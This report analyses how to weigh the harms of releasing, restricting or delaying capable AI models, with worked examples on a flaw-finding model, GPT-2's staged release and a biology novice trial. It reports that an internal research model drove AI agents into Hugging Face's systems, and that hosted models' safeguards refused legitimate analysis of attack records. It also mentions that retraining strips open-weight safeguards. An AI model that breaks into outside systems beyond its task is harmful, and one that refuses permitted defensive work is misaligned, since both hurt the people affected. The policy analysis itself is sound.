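# Assessing the unintended harms of releasing, restricting or delaying capable AI systems

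## Why releasing, restricting and delaying can each do harm

The developer of a capable AI system, or a government with authority over that developer, decides who may use the system and when they may start. It can release the system to the public, restrict it to some users or uses, or delay it. Each choice can unintentionally harm people. An assessment of these harms compares the choices and counts both the harm a decision causes and the harm it fails to prevent, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

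A model that finds flaws in software is equally useful to maintainers who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them. If the developer releases the model, a criminal with little skill may use it to shut down a hospital that runs unpatched software. If the developer restricts the model to large firms, the volunteers who maintain a widely used program may miss a flaw that an attacker finds by other means. If the developer delays the model for six months, people may meanwhile lose money or medical records through flaws that the model would have exposed in time. Such models exist. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the AI company Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was skilled at finding flaws that malicious hackers could turn into weapons.

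### The three choices and the range of access

Releasing a system here means making it available to the general public. The developer can offer a hosted service, running the model on its own machines and answering users' requests, or publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training. Restricting a system means limiting who may use it, or what it will do for them, while some people keep access. Delaying a system means postponing its public availability.

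A developer can restrict a model by adding safeguards, without excluding any users. According to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, and the version called Fable 5.1 has safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI research that Mythos 5.1 lacks. A delay may last until a fixed date or until the developer meets a condition. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A single decision can also both restrict and delay a model. In June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and described this as a temporary step towards wider availability within weeks.

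Access comes in degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted the AI systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. The right-hand column of the table below shows what a developer can still reverse at each level.

| Level | Who can use the system | What the developer can still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most the developer's own staff | All use, at any moment |
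| Gradual or staged | A widening circle, or the public with successively larger versions | The stages still to come |
| Hosted | People who use a website or app that the developer runs | Any user's access, or the whole service |
| Cloud or API | Programmers whose software sends requests to the model | The same, with usage records and limits on volume to help |
| Downloadable | Anyone with the weights and the hardware to run them | Nothing, for copies already made |
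| Fully open | The same people, who also have the training data and code | Nothing, and others can rebuild the system |

Staged release doesn't quite fit this list because it is a timetable, while the other five are kinds of access. Solaiman treats vetting as a choice separate from the level of access. A developer can offer a hosted service, or even a download, to everyone or only to people it has approved.

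Keeping a model inside the company that built it also carries risk, because harm can begin before any outsider has access. In internal deployment, the company uses the model for real work, often with real tools. OpenAI distinguishes this from external deployment and from research, in which staff keep the model in sealed-off computing environments. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigation identified the main driver as a research model that existed only inside OpenAI, as Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. By November, people at both OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to reserve future models entirely for internal use. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson said of that idea, as quoted by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too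 unsafe*.

### What a developer can take back

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it, block individual users or cap the number of requests. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US government directive, days after unveiling them. Such measures affect only future use, so a user who has already obtained a list of software flaws keeps it. Vetting users is also imperfect, because approved users can share passwords or screens, and Solaiman points out that the developer cannot fully monitor this. She still considers vetting a useful barrier for hosted systems.

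She calls it unreliable for downloads, since one recipient can pass the file to others. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer a hosted version first and the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted version opened. Nobody can recall open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove the safeguards that came with them, and Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Release* that outsiders have little or no ability to monitor a model running on a user's own hardware.

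The same researchers distinguish between having a model's file and being able to use it. Even when compressed, Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end processors, which cost at least $200,000 before servers. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 processors for its much larger Kimi K3. Costs on this scale keep out teenagers and small hospitals but do little to stop a state. They also protect less than they seem to, because the copy is permanent and can become cheaper to run as engineers find better ways to compress models.

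A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot undo harm that the model would have prevented in the meantime. For example, burglars might exploit a flaw that the model would have exposed. Withheld weights can also be stolen, and once thieves have copied them, they are as impossible to recover as published weights. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason for care over releasing open weights, but a much weaker reason against a monitored trial on the developer's own servers, which the developer can end on the day it sees trouble.

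### Two kinds of error

Whoever decides whether to release, restrict or delay an AI system must do so before knowing what effects it will have. They may release a system that does harm, or hold back one that would have prevented harm. Unless the evidence improves, a rule that makes one of these errors less common makes the other more common.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between stopping harmful models and withholding beneficial ones. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 models, of which 10 would do more harm than good if released and 90 would do more good than harm. Its test catches 80% of the harmful models and wrongly stops 20% of the beneficial ones, so it lets through 2 harmful models and holds back 18 beneficial ones. If the regulator sets a stricter pass mark that catches 95% of the harmful models and wrongly stops 50% of the beneficial ones, it lets through an average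 of 0.5 harmful models and holds back 45 beneficial ones. The stricter mark prevents 1.5 more harmful releases but withholds 27 more beneficial models, so it is worth having only if one harmful release does more than 18 times as much damage as one mistaken refusal.

A factor of 18 is easy to believe for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, but not for one whose worst likely use is spam. Neither "when in doubt, wait" nor "when in doubt, publish" can be right for both models, and a reviewer who counts only one of the two errors cannot tell the cases apart. A better test can reduce both errors at once, which is the main argument for spending time on evaluation.

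Wrongly releasing a model can also be easier to detect than wrongly withholding it. If someone uses a released model in an attack, an investigation may trace the attack back to the developer. But an attack that an unreleased model would have prevented looks like any other attack. Solaiman does include lost opportunities among the possible harms of AI systems, such as when a group falls behind because it lacks access to a system.

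### Risk tradeoff analysis

Other fields faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Risk versus Risk*, a 1995 collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, Graham and Wiener examined measures against one danger that had created or worsened another, such as bans on hazardous chemicals that led manufacturers to adopt riskier substitutes. Risk tradeoff analysis, the method that grew out of this work, starts by distinguishing the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the same measure increases.

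*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) gives figures for car airbags in the United States, from their introduction in the 1980s to a federal count published in 1997. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The combined figures strongly favour airbags, but they obscure the passenger side, where one child died for roughly every five people saved. A measure can also remove something useful along with something dangerous. One of Wiener's other examples is a ban on asbestos, which prevents cancers but may increase road deaths, because asbestos made an excellent brake lining.

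Restricting the flaw-finding model also has a target risk, which is use by attackers, and a countervailing risk, which is the flaws that defenders without access fail to find. Releasing the model reverses these roles, so missed flaws become the target risk and use by attackers becomes the countervailing risk.

Graham and Wiener picture the best available combinations of protection against both risks as a curve, or frontier. A manufacturer that makes airbags less powerful moves along the curve, saving more children but fewer adults. A manufacturer that invents an airbag that adjusts to the passenger shifts the whole curve outwards and saves more of both, a change Wiener calls "risk-superior". Defender-first release, which gives selected defenders a model before the public gets it, is an attempt at such a shift. Its success depends on how fast those defenders work and whether the developer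 chose the right ones.

Wiener attributes competent institutions' neglect of countervailing risks to divided responsibilities, selective attention to certain hazards, the influence of louder interest groups and the cost of studying side effects. An AI developer has some reason to err towards caution, since the public will blame it for an attack made with its model but hardly ever for an attack on a firm that it denied access. But financial incentives favour less caution. In Commey's formal model of release decisions, a private laboratory weighs its profit against only the share of the harm that it bears itself, while other people bear the rest. These pressures may not cancel out.

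Wiener lists these tradeoffs to show how common countervailing risks are, without vouching for each one. Critics of regulation like to cite such tradeoffs, but he guards against that use of his examples. He thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, though he concedes that this is hard to test. He also insists on counting only the added risk. A worker who cleans up a toxic site runs a risk, but the cleanup is responsible only for the difference between that risk and the risk of the job the worker would otherwise have had. AI researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the same kind of difference, the risk a new model adds beyond that of existing tools.

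Wiener's rule is to choose the option that most reduces the target risk after subtracting any increase in countervailing risks, while keeping down the combined burden of deliberation and remaining errors. The burden of deliberation matters a good deal for AI because time spent on review is itself a delay.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known early attempt to manage these risks through timing was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a model that continued any passage of text with plausible paragraphs. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but released only a small version. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was concerned people would use the full model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The company knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and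 to give the field time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment that might prove wrong.

Researchers immediately disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Some saw it as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). EFF, the American digital-rights group, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but it criticised how the company had done so and warned against hinting at dangers without evidence.

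OpenAI then published the model in steps, starting with a version that had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Commey counts 264 days between the announcement and that final release. Before the May release, OpenAI weighed factors including how soon others would replicate the model and how much demand there was for beneficial uses, so it considered both kinds of error.

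OpenAI used the delay before releasing the full GPT-2 model to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 in order of size. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company judged too low for the detector to be used on its own. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse.

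That last finding rests on monitoring of public discussion, where Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) saw talk of spam and phishing but no code. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, they concluded that low-skilled actors were a less immediate threat than they had feared, but said that sophisticated criminals and states could be at work unobserved. The episode also doesn't show whether the delay prevented misuse or whether there was little to prevent. The text still needed a good deal of human supervision before it would reliably convince anyone, which favours the second explanation.

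By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five outside groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich built a copy but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers, while students at Brown University published theirs, partly to prove that replication was possible. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer work as a strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version. But other laboratories adopted staged release for their own models, so OpenAI's example had some influence on norms.

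OpenAI's closing list of findings covers persuasion, misuse, detection and bias, but includes no estimate of how much the wait harmed programmers and writers already building tools on the smaller versions. That harm was probably small with GPT-2, but it is harder to assume the same of delays in 2026. Xataka reported in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all begun offering their most capable models first, and sometimes only, to users they trusted.

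## Listing the options and the people each one affects

Before estimating any probabilities, an assessor lists the options and the people each one could affect, because it is impossible to compare options or count harm to people missing from those lists.

### Stating the decision

A usable statement of the decision names the capability, the date, the time horizon and the options. The capability needs to be narrow because Commey defines an adequate substitute relative to one particular capability. A model that can replace another for finding software flaws may not be able to replace it for breaking into a network unaided, reconstructing an attack or deploying repairs. An assessor should therefore write "finds exploitable flaws in source code and explains how to repair them", which can be checked against other models, rather than "cyber capability", which is so broad that many models would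 seem to be substitutes.

The date of a list of substitutes matters because new ones appear quickly. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the Beijing company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM 5.2 in mid-June 2026. A list made on 1 June would have omitted the model, but six weeks later Hugging Face was relying on it while under attack.

The time horizon is the period over which the assessor counts effects, and it has to be the same for every option. It can determine the result on its own. A six-month delay removes all public access over a six-month horizon, but only a tenth of it over five years. A short horizon makes open weights look safer than they are, because copies stay in circulation after the period ends.

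Many reviews list too few options because they ask only whether to release a system. The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it is now revising. In the part called Map, an organisation describes a system's setting, uses, benefits and costs. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), this description should inform an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. That is a sensible screen for a bank considering a chatbot, but for a developer with a finished model each answer covers several options. "No" could mean a permanent refusal, a three-month wait or a trial with 50 hospitals, and "yes" could mean a monitored service or a downloadable file that nobody can withdraw.

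Commey's formal model shows how comparing only two policies can miss better ones. He scores four policies by benefit minus harm, so higher is better. Using baseline inputs that are illustrative assumptions rather than measurements, early access for selected defenders followed by public release scores −1.067, immediate open weights with safeguards −1.112, controlled access −1.459, and open weights with minimal restrictions −1.955. A reviewer who compared only the last two would choose controlled access and miss the two policies that score higher. Each policy scores best under some of the inputs he tested, so the scores don't show which policy is best for any actual AI model.

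An assessor should write down at least three options that the developer could carry out by the decision date, including mixed ones. It helps to vary separately who gets access, what the model will do for them and when access widens. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's framework for developers of large models and lists structured access and staged release among its controls. It also recommends documenting the options considered and the reasons for the choice, which lets an auditor see what the developer rejected.

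Some options involve no AI. NIST's *Map*, a playbook that accompanies the framework, suggests looking for non-AI alternatives that would lead to more trustworthy outcomes. For a flaw-finding model, one alternative is to pay volunteer maintainers to run conventional code scanners. The developer could combine this with a delay, which counts as an option only once somebody has written down what will end it.

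### Deciding who belongs on the list

Commey's model has three groups: skilled attackers, opportunistic attackers and a scattered population of defenders. These are enough for studying who gets a capability first but too few for listing the people affected, because a patient whose records are stolen appears only as part of the total harm.

A fuller list has at least nine groups: ordinary users, defenders the developer has vetted, defenders it has left out, small organisations with no security staff, people abroad, skilled attackers, casual attackers, people who never use the model but bear the harm, and future users. Attackers belong on the list because each option changes what they can do to others, and their gains count as other people's losses. Skilled and casual attackers need separate rows because the same safeguard can stop a teenager but barely slow a state agency.

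The rows also depend on the capability. In comments on draft federal guidance about the misuse of AI, CDT and Data & Society, two American research and advocacy groups, pointed out that sexual images made without consent disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people, while different kinds of phishing deceive people of different ages. A developer assessing an image generator would therefore need rows that one assessing a flaw-finding model would not.

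The assessor can then fill in a table with these columns:

| Column | What to enter | How to check the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Group | People who would gain or lose in similar ways | Split the group if one option would treat two members differently |
| Gains and losses, with a column for each option | What changes for the group against the baseline | Use the same baseline throughout, and look for both gains and losses |
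| Substitutes | Other routes to an adequate version of the capability | Ask whether this group could pay for the substitute, run it and get useful work from it |
| Exposure | How badly an attack would hurt the group, and how soon it could recover | Look at past incidents and repair times |
| Voice | Who speaks for the group to the decision-maker | Name a person or an organisation |

Assessors can easily list too many models in the substitutes column if they count every downloadable model as usable. Solaiman and colleagues divide usable access into three parts. Resourcing is the cost of hardware, electricity and staff. Technical usability is whether a person with ordinary skills can operate the system, which often depends on whether it has a simple interface. Utility is how useful the system is for the task, and sparse documentation can limit this for researchers. Improving any of the three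 can also help people who would misuse the model, since an interface that lets a nurse use it also lets an attacker who cannot program use it.

A group may also prefer one kind of access over another. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can keep sensitive data private and stay on the same version, whereas a hosted model can change without notice. But running the model itself has a high upfront cost and requires people who can maintain the system.

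### How context changes the harm

The same model can do very different amounts of harm in two places. Suppose attackers use a released model to find 20 flaws in software that a bank and a rural clinic both run. After each discovery, the bank takes 3 days to install a repair and the clinic takes 90. The bank has 60 flaw-days of exposure (20 × 3) and the clinic has 1,800 (20 × 90). A test of the model would give the same result for both, although the clinic is exposed for 30 times as long.

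CDT and Data & Society list what an assessor needs to know about such settings: which malicious people have access, what they want, what equipment and knowledge they already have, and how well society can withstand an attack. They call an assessment "sociotechnical" if it covers people and institutions as well as the technology. They favor this kind of assessment because they think technical staff alone will misjudge how misuse happens and whom it hurts.

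An assessor can find options by starting from the harm and working backwards. For example, a hospital might close its emergency department after an attack because it ran software with a known flaw, an attacker could exploit that flaw, and the backups failed. The harm is worse if no hospital nearby has spare beds. Changing the model affects the attacker's ability and perhaps how soon somebody repairs the flaw, but not the backups. Starting from the closed department therefore gives the assessor more options to consider, such as releasing the model together with three months of help for clinics that are slow to install repairs. An assessor who starts from the model's capabilities will think mainly of filters and access rules, and may count a refused request as a success even if the attacker then gets the answer elsewhere.

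Context analysis has drawbacks. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot study every clinic, and it controls its own model far more directly than it controls other people's backups. The developer could also use a long list of social causes to shift blame onto a hospital with an old computer system. And some harms, such as a successful biological attack, might overwhelm almost any local defence, so differences between settings matter less. Context analysis is most useful where defences vary widely, as they do with software flaws.

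NIST suggests analysing the time frame, geographic area, physical and social environment and cultural norms in which people will use the system. According to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a partnership led by the US Treasury announced a version of NIST's framework for financial firms in February 2026. It has 230 controls, one of which has firms consult stakeholders about preventing harm. A bank can analyse its own setting well because it knows its customers. A developer that sells to banks, clinics and hobbyists needs several such analyses, and could begin with the settings where an attack would do the most damage.

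The benefits of a release also depend on people's capacity to use the model. Commey extends his own model to include a lag of up to nine months between the release of weights and their effective use. With this lag, immediate release with safeguards beats a defender-first period only if defenders put the released model to work sooner than skilled attackers do. The assessor therefore needs to find out both when a clinic's software supplier could download the model and how long the supplier would take to use it.

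### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has a model on 1 March that finds exploitable flaws in source code and explains how to repair them. The assessment covers the next two years and compares three options with keeping the model inside the company. The developer could release a hosted service with safeguards that block requests for attack code, admit only vetted security teams for the full two years, or wait six months before releasing the same hosted service. A weaker open-weight model already finds some of the same flaws. The entries below are first guesses that an assessor would go on to test.

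| Group | Release with safeguards | Vetted users only | Six months' delay | Substitutes | Exposure | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programmers | Can check their code, but meet some mistaken refusals | No direct gain | As release, six months later | Scanners, weaker open model | Medium | Complaints online |
| Vetted defenders | Same service as everyone else | Early access with fewer refusals | Nothing for six months | Rival models, skilled staff | High, but quick to repair | Strong |
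| Excluded defenders | Can find and repair flaws, with some refusals | Second-hand repairs at best | Nothing for six months | Weaker open model, with suitable hardware | High | Weak |
| Small organisations | Gain if a supplier uses the model for them | Gain if vetted firms repair their software | Wait for repairs | Few | High, and slow to repair | Weak |
| People abroad | Gain where the service is available | Little, if vetting favours domestic firms | As release, six months later | Foreign models | Varies | Little or none |
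| Skilled attackers | Some gain, by evading safeguards | Small gain, through stolen accounts | Little until release | Rival models, own tools | Not applicable | None needed |
| Casual attackers | Whatever the safeguards miss | Almost nothing | Nothing until release | Few | Not applicable | None needed |
| Non-users, such as patients | Safer if repairs outpace attacks | Safer where vetted firms maintain the software | Today's risks for six more months | None | High, with no means of reducing it | None |
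| Future users | Repaired software, or lasting damage | Perhaps a market with a few privileged firms | Depends on work done during the delay | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The assessor should not add up the rows, because they overlap. A clinic in Kenya, for example, is both a small organisation and abroad. The rows also differ enormously in size. They are mainly useful for exposing the assumptions each option depends on.

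With vetted access, most of the direct gain goes to the group that can most easily contact the developer. Excluded defenders, small organisations and many people abroad depend on repairs that the vetted teams pass on. The option can still be worthwhile, since a repair to a widely used program can protect millions of people who never used the model. The assessor next needs to find out which important programs the vetted teams don't cover. Suppose hospitals depend on 1,000 programs and the vetted teams look after 600, leaving 400 uncovered. Admitting 40 volunteers who maintain 200 of those would halve the gap and require 40 more background checks.

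The delay is better for a group than immediate release only if something improves in the meantime. If the developer's staff spend the six months finding flaws and reporting them to maintainers, patients may be safer on the day of release. If they only wait, the same race between attackers and defenders starts later. The entry for delay should therefore name the work, who will do it and what result would end the wait.

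Given these weaknesses, the developer could consider a fourth option, which is to admit vetted teams and volunteer maintainers for 90 days, then release the service with safeguards if these participants have repaired the most serious flaws. Excluded defenders would get access sooner than under the delay, and casual attackers would get it later than under immediate release. However, a skilled attacker might steal or buy any of the additional accounts. The assessor can add this option as another column and judge it by the same questions.

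### The refusals that Hugging Face's responders met

A table like this can leave people out even when they already have access to the models. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, the company's responders had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models through commercial services. They had to submit large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

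The responders turned to GLM 5.2 and ran it on their own machines, so the attack data and the credentials it contained never left the company. With AI agents analysing the log, they reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the intruders had accessed and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days.

In the worked example, these responders would not fit neatly into any row of the table. An assessor would have marked them as people with access because they were paying users of hosted models, but the models refused to analyse the attack records. The table needs a row for organisations under attack, with "analysis of attack records" entered as a likely loss under any option with safeguards. The loss was foreseeable. Two weeks earlier, according to the trade publication The Stack, Anthropic said it had deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests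 that were probably harmless. Hugging Face has not named the models that refused, so they may not have been Anthropic's.

A row for organisations under attack would also have changed the options. Developers could let a model explain malicious code that it would refuse to write, or they could register responders in advance, since registration during an emergency would be too slow and would invite attackers to pose as victims. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme for defenders only after the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's own internal tests had caused the break-in, so an assessor listing the people affected by keeping a model internal should include those at outside organisations like Hugging Face.

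Hugging Face does not report how many requests the safeguards blocked or how much time it lost to refusals, and it has a commercial interest in open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further and concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. The case doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows that safeguards obstructed one legitimate use but does not show how many attackers the same safeguards stopped. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

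Hugging Face could use GLM 5.2 as a substitute because it had suitable hardware and people who knew how to run large models. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked what a small organisation without such machines could do, and whether a much smaller model would be good enough. Another replied that four small computers could run GLM 5.2 at reasonable cost, but gave no test results. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. For a clinic with one part-time technician, an assessor should enter "none" under substitutes until somebody shows that the clinic has a workable one.

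### Who can be consulted, and who speaks for the others

Asking responders beforehand would probably have revealed the problem, and the most obvious way to fill in the table is to talk to the people it lists. NIST's framework includes regular feedback from people outside the development team. But a developer often cannot describe an unreleased model's most dangerous abilities without helping attackers or rivals. Barrett and colleagues propose leaving details such as security vulnerabilities out of public documents but sharing them with auditors and the organisations through which companies exchange security information. A developer can also ask about a type of capability without confirming that its model has it. For example, a hospital technician can explain how long repairs take without knowing which model prompted the question.

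Organised groups find it easier to take part. NIST's consortium of outside organisations, which advises it on measuring AI, had grown to about 280 members before the agency sought more in 2026. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST looks for organisations with relevant technical capabilities and admits them first come, first served. That favours organisations with staff who watch for calls for members. NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, so outsiders cannot easily see whose concerns it heard.

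Even a well-attended consultation can mislead an assessor who counts opinions, because fifty vendors may make the same point while one volunteer maintainer supplies the only new fact. NIST's playbook says that decisions can take account of stakeholders' feedback but should stay independent of their financial and reputational interests. This is hard for a developer, which has such interests itself. An assessor can reduce the risk somewhat by asking each group what it does now, how long it takes and what records support the answer, before asking which option it prefers.

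Some people cannot give the assessor useful answers. Future users don't yet exist, patients do not know which software their hospital runs, and attackers would lie. The assessor needs a different kind of stand-in for each. Hired testers can play attackers with different budgets and levels of skill. Hospital technicians and patient groups can describe what happens when systems fail, and security teams abroad can report whether a service is available in their countries. CDT and Data & Society suggest consulting social psychologists about deception and epidemiologists about biological risks, along with advocacy groups and the populations most likely to be targeted.

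MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that more than 400 people joined a NIST workshop on AI incidents, and that the agency plans a standing community where responders can identify gaps and inform its guidance. Participants emphasised that responders need access to useful evidence and a clear division of responsibilities between companies. Such a group could tell a developer which security tasks its safeguards are likely to obstruct before the developer finalises them.

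Organizations that speak for affected people also have interests of their own. A hospital association represents hospitals' financial interests as well as patients, and an advocacy group may need a cause that attracts donors. If an important group has no independent voice, the developer can appoint an advocate for it, show the advocate the confidential evidence, and put their objections on file unedited. If even the advocate cannot estimate an effect, the right entry is "unknown", with a note of what evidence would settle it, because readers can easily mistake a blank cell for zero.

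## Estimating the harm that release adds

A test may show that a model finds exploitable flaws in the software that clinics use. But the assessor needs to know how many more clinics would have to close if the developer released the model. That number depends on attackers, defenders and existing tools, which no test of the model alone can measure.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk. The steps are designed for deliberate misuse of open-weight models, so an assessor has to estimate the risk of accidents separately. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete. They thought none of those six could show on its own that open models had added to the danger, though they didn't call the studies wrong.

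### From a capability to an estimate

Suppose the developer in the earlier example is also considering publishing the weights of its flaw-finding model. The figures for clinics below are invented.

The assessor first identifies the misuse, who would attempt it and how. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Here the attackers are small criminal groups with basic programming skills, a few thousand dollars and a month to spend; an attack by a state agency would need a separate estimate. The groups look for a flaw in a clinic's software, break in and lock its records until it pays.

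With open weights, the groups' own skill matters less than it seems to. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for less skilled people to download. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM 5.2, produced the framework jointly.

The next step is to estimate the existing risk. Attackers have long had programs, some of them free, that search for flaws automatically. Suppose criminal groups already make 2,000 attempts on clinics each year and 10% succeed, for 200 break-ins. This count includes attacks that use the weaker open-weight model already in circulation, because those will continue whatever the developer decides.

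Existing defences determine how many break-ins do serious harm. If backups keep 80% of the affected clinics open, 40 close each year.

The assessor then needs evidence that release would add to this. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had automated flaw-finding with an open model, and they judged the added risk low. That judgment was reasonable for the models of the time, but the assessor can't assume it holds for a model like Mythos, whose own developer warned of its skill at finding flaws. For a new model, the assessor could hire testers with the criminals' skills and budget to attack copies of clinic software, with some testers using the model and others using only existing tools.

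The testers should be free to retrain the model, because criminals would be. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make this laborious. Suppose the testers break in 20% of the time with the model, twice as often as without it. The assessor also raises the number of attempts to 2,500, expecting more people to try once attacks are easier. There would then be 500 break-ins and 100 closures, which is 60 more closures than before. The number of attempts is the weakest part of this estimate, since testers can show how often an attack works but not how many people will try it.

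Defenders will also respond, so the assessor asks how easily they could counter the new attacks. Software suppliers can run the same model and repair the flaws it finds. Language models have already helped OSS-Fuzz, a popular flaw-finding tool, cover more code. If repairs bring the share of successful attempts down to 15%, 75 clinics close, 35 more than without release.

Developers can also try to build a defence into the weights by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which this resisted malicious retraining ten times as effectively as defences added later. Filtering would probably do little to limit hacking, though, because the skill is closely tied to defending software. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities of this kind.

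The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. The table covers a case where the assessor is unsure how far repairs will go. In every row, backups keep 80% of the affected clinics open.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Share that get in | Clinics that close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 2,000 | 10% | 40 | |
| Release, no new repairs | 2,500 | 20% | 100 | +60 |
| Release, best guess about repairs | 2,500 | 15% | 75 | +35 |
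| Release, fast and thorough repairs | 2,500 | 6% | 30 | −10 |
| Release, repairs fail and attackers improve | 2,500 | 25% | 125 | +85 |

The testers found that the success rate doubled, which is compatible with anything from 10 fewer closures to 85 more. Finding out how quickly suppliers repair their software and clinics install the repairs would narrow this range more than further tests of the model would.

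The result should be expressed as a number of closures, not only as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The estimate should also specify which alternative the release is being compared with. The increase of 35 closures is relative to no release at all. If a hosted service would add 20 through users who evade its safeguards, publishing the weights adds only 15 more than hosting. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe simply because their developers control them.

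They also acknowledge that their six steps don't weigh the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding a model, and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The estimate therefore fills one column of the assessor's table and isn't enough on its own to make the decision.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Direct evidence of added risk is scarce, and developers often rely on benchmarks, which are sets of questions for a model to answer. A high score on a virology benchmark doesn't show that a beginner could use the model's advice in a laboratory.

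*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups tried without human guidance to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

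Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. LLM users also got further before failing, with a larger share of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which may be why they helped less with assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

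The lack of a significant difference does not show that LLMs added no risk, because so few people completed the core tasks that the trial had little power, meaning little chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete them. Using the completion rates they observed, they calculated that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result for the core tasks is compatible with LLM users succeeding a quarter as often as the internet group, or 2.6 times as often.

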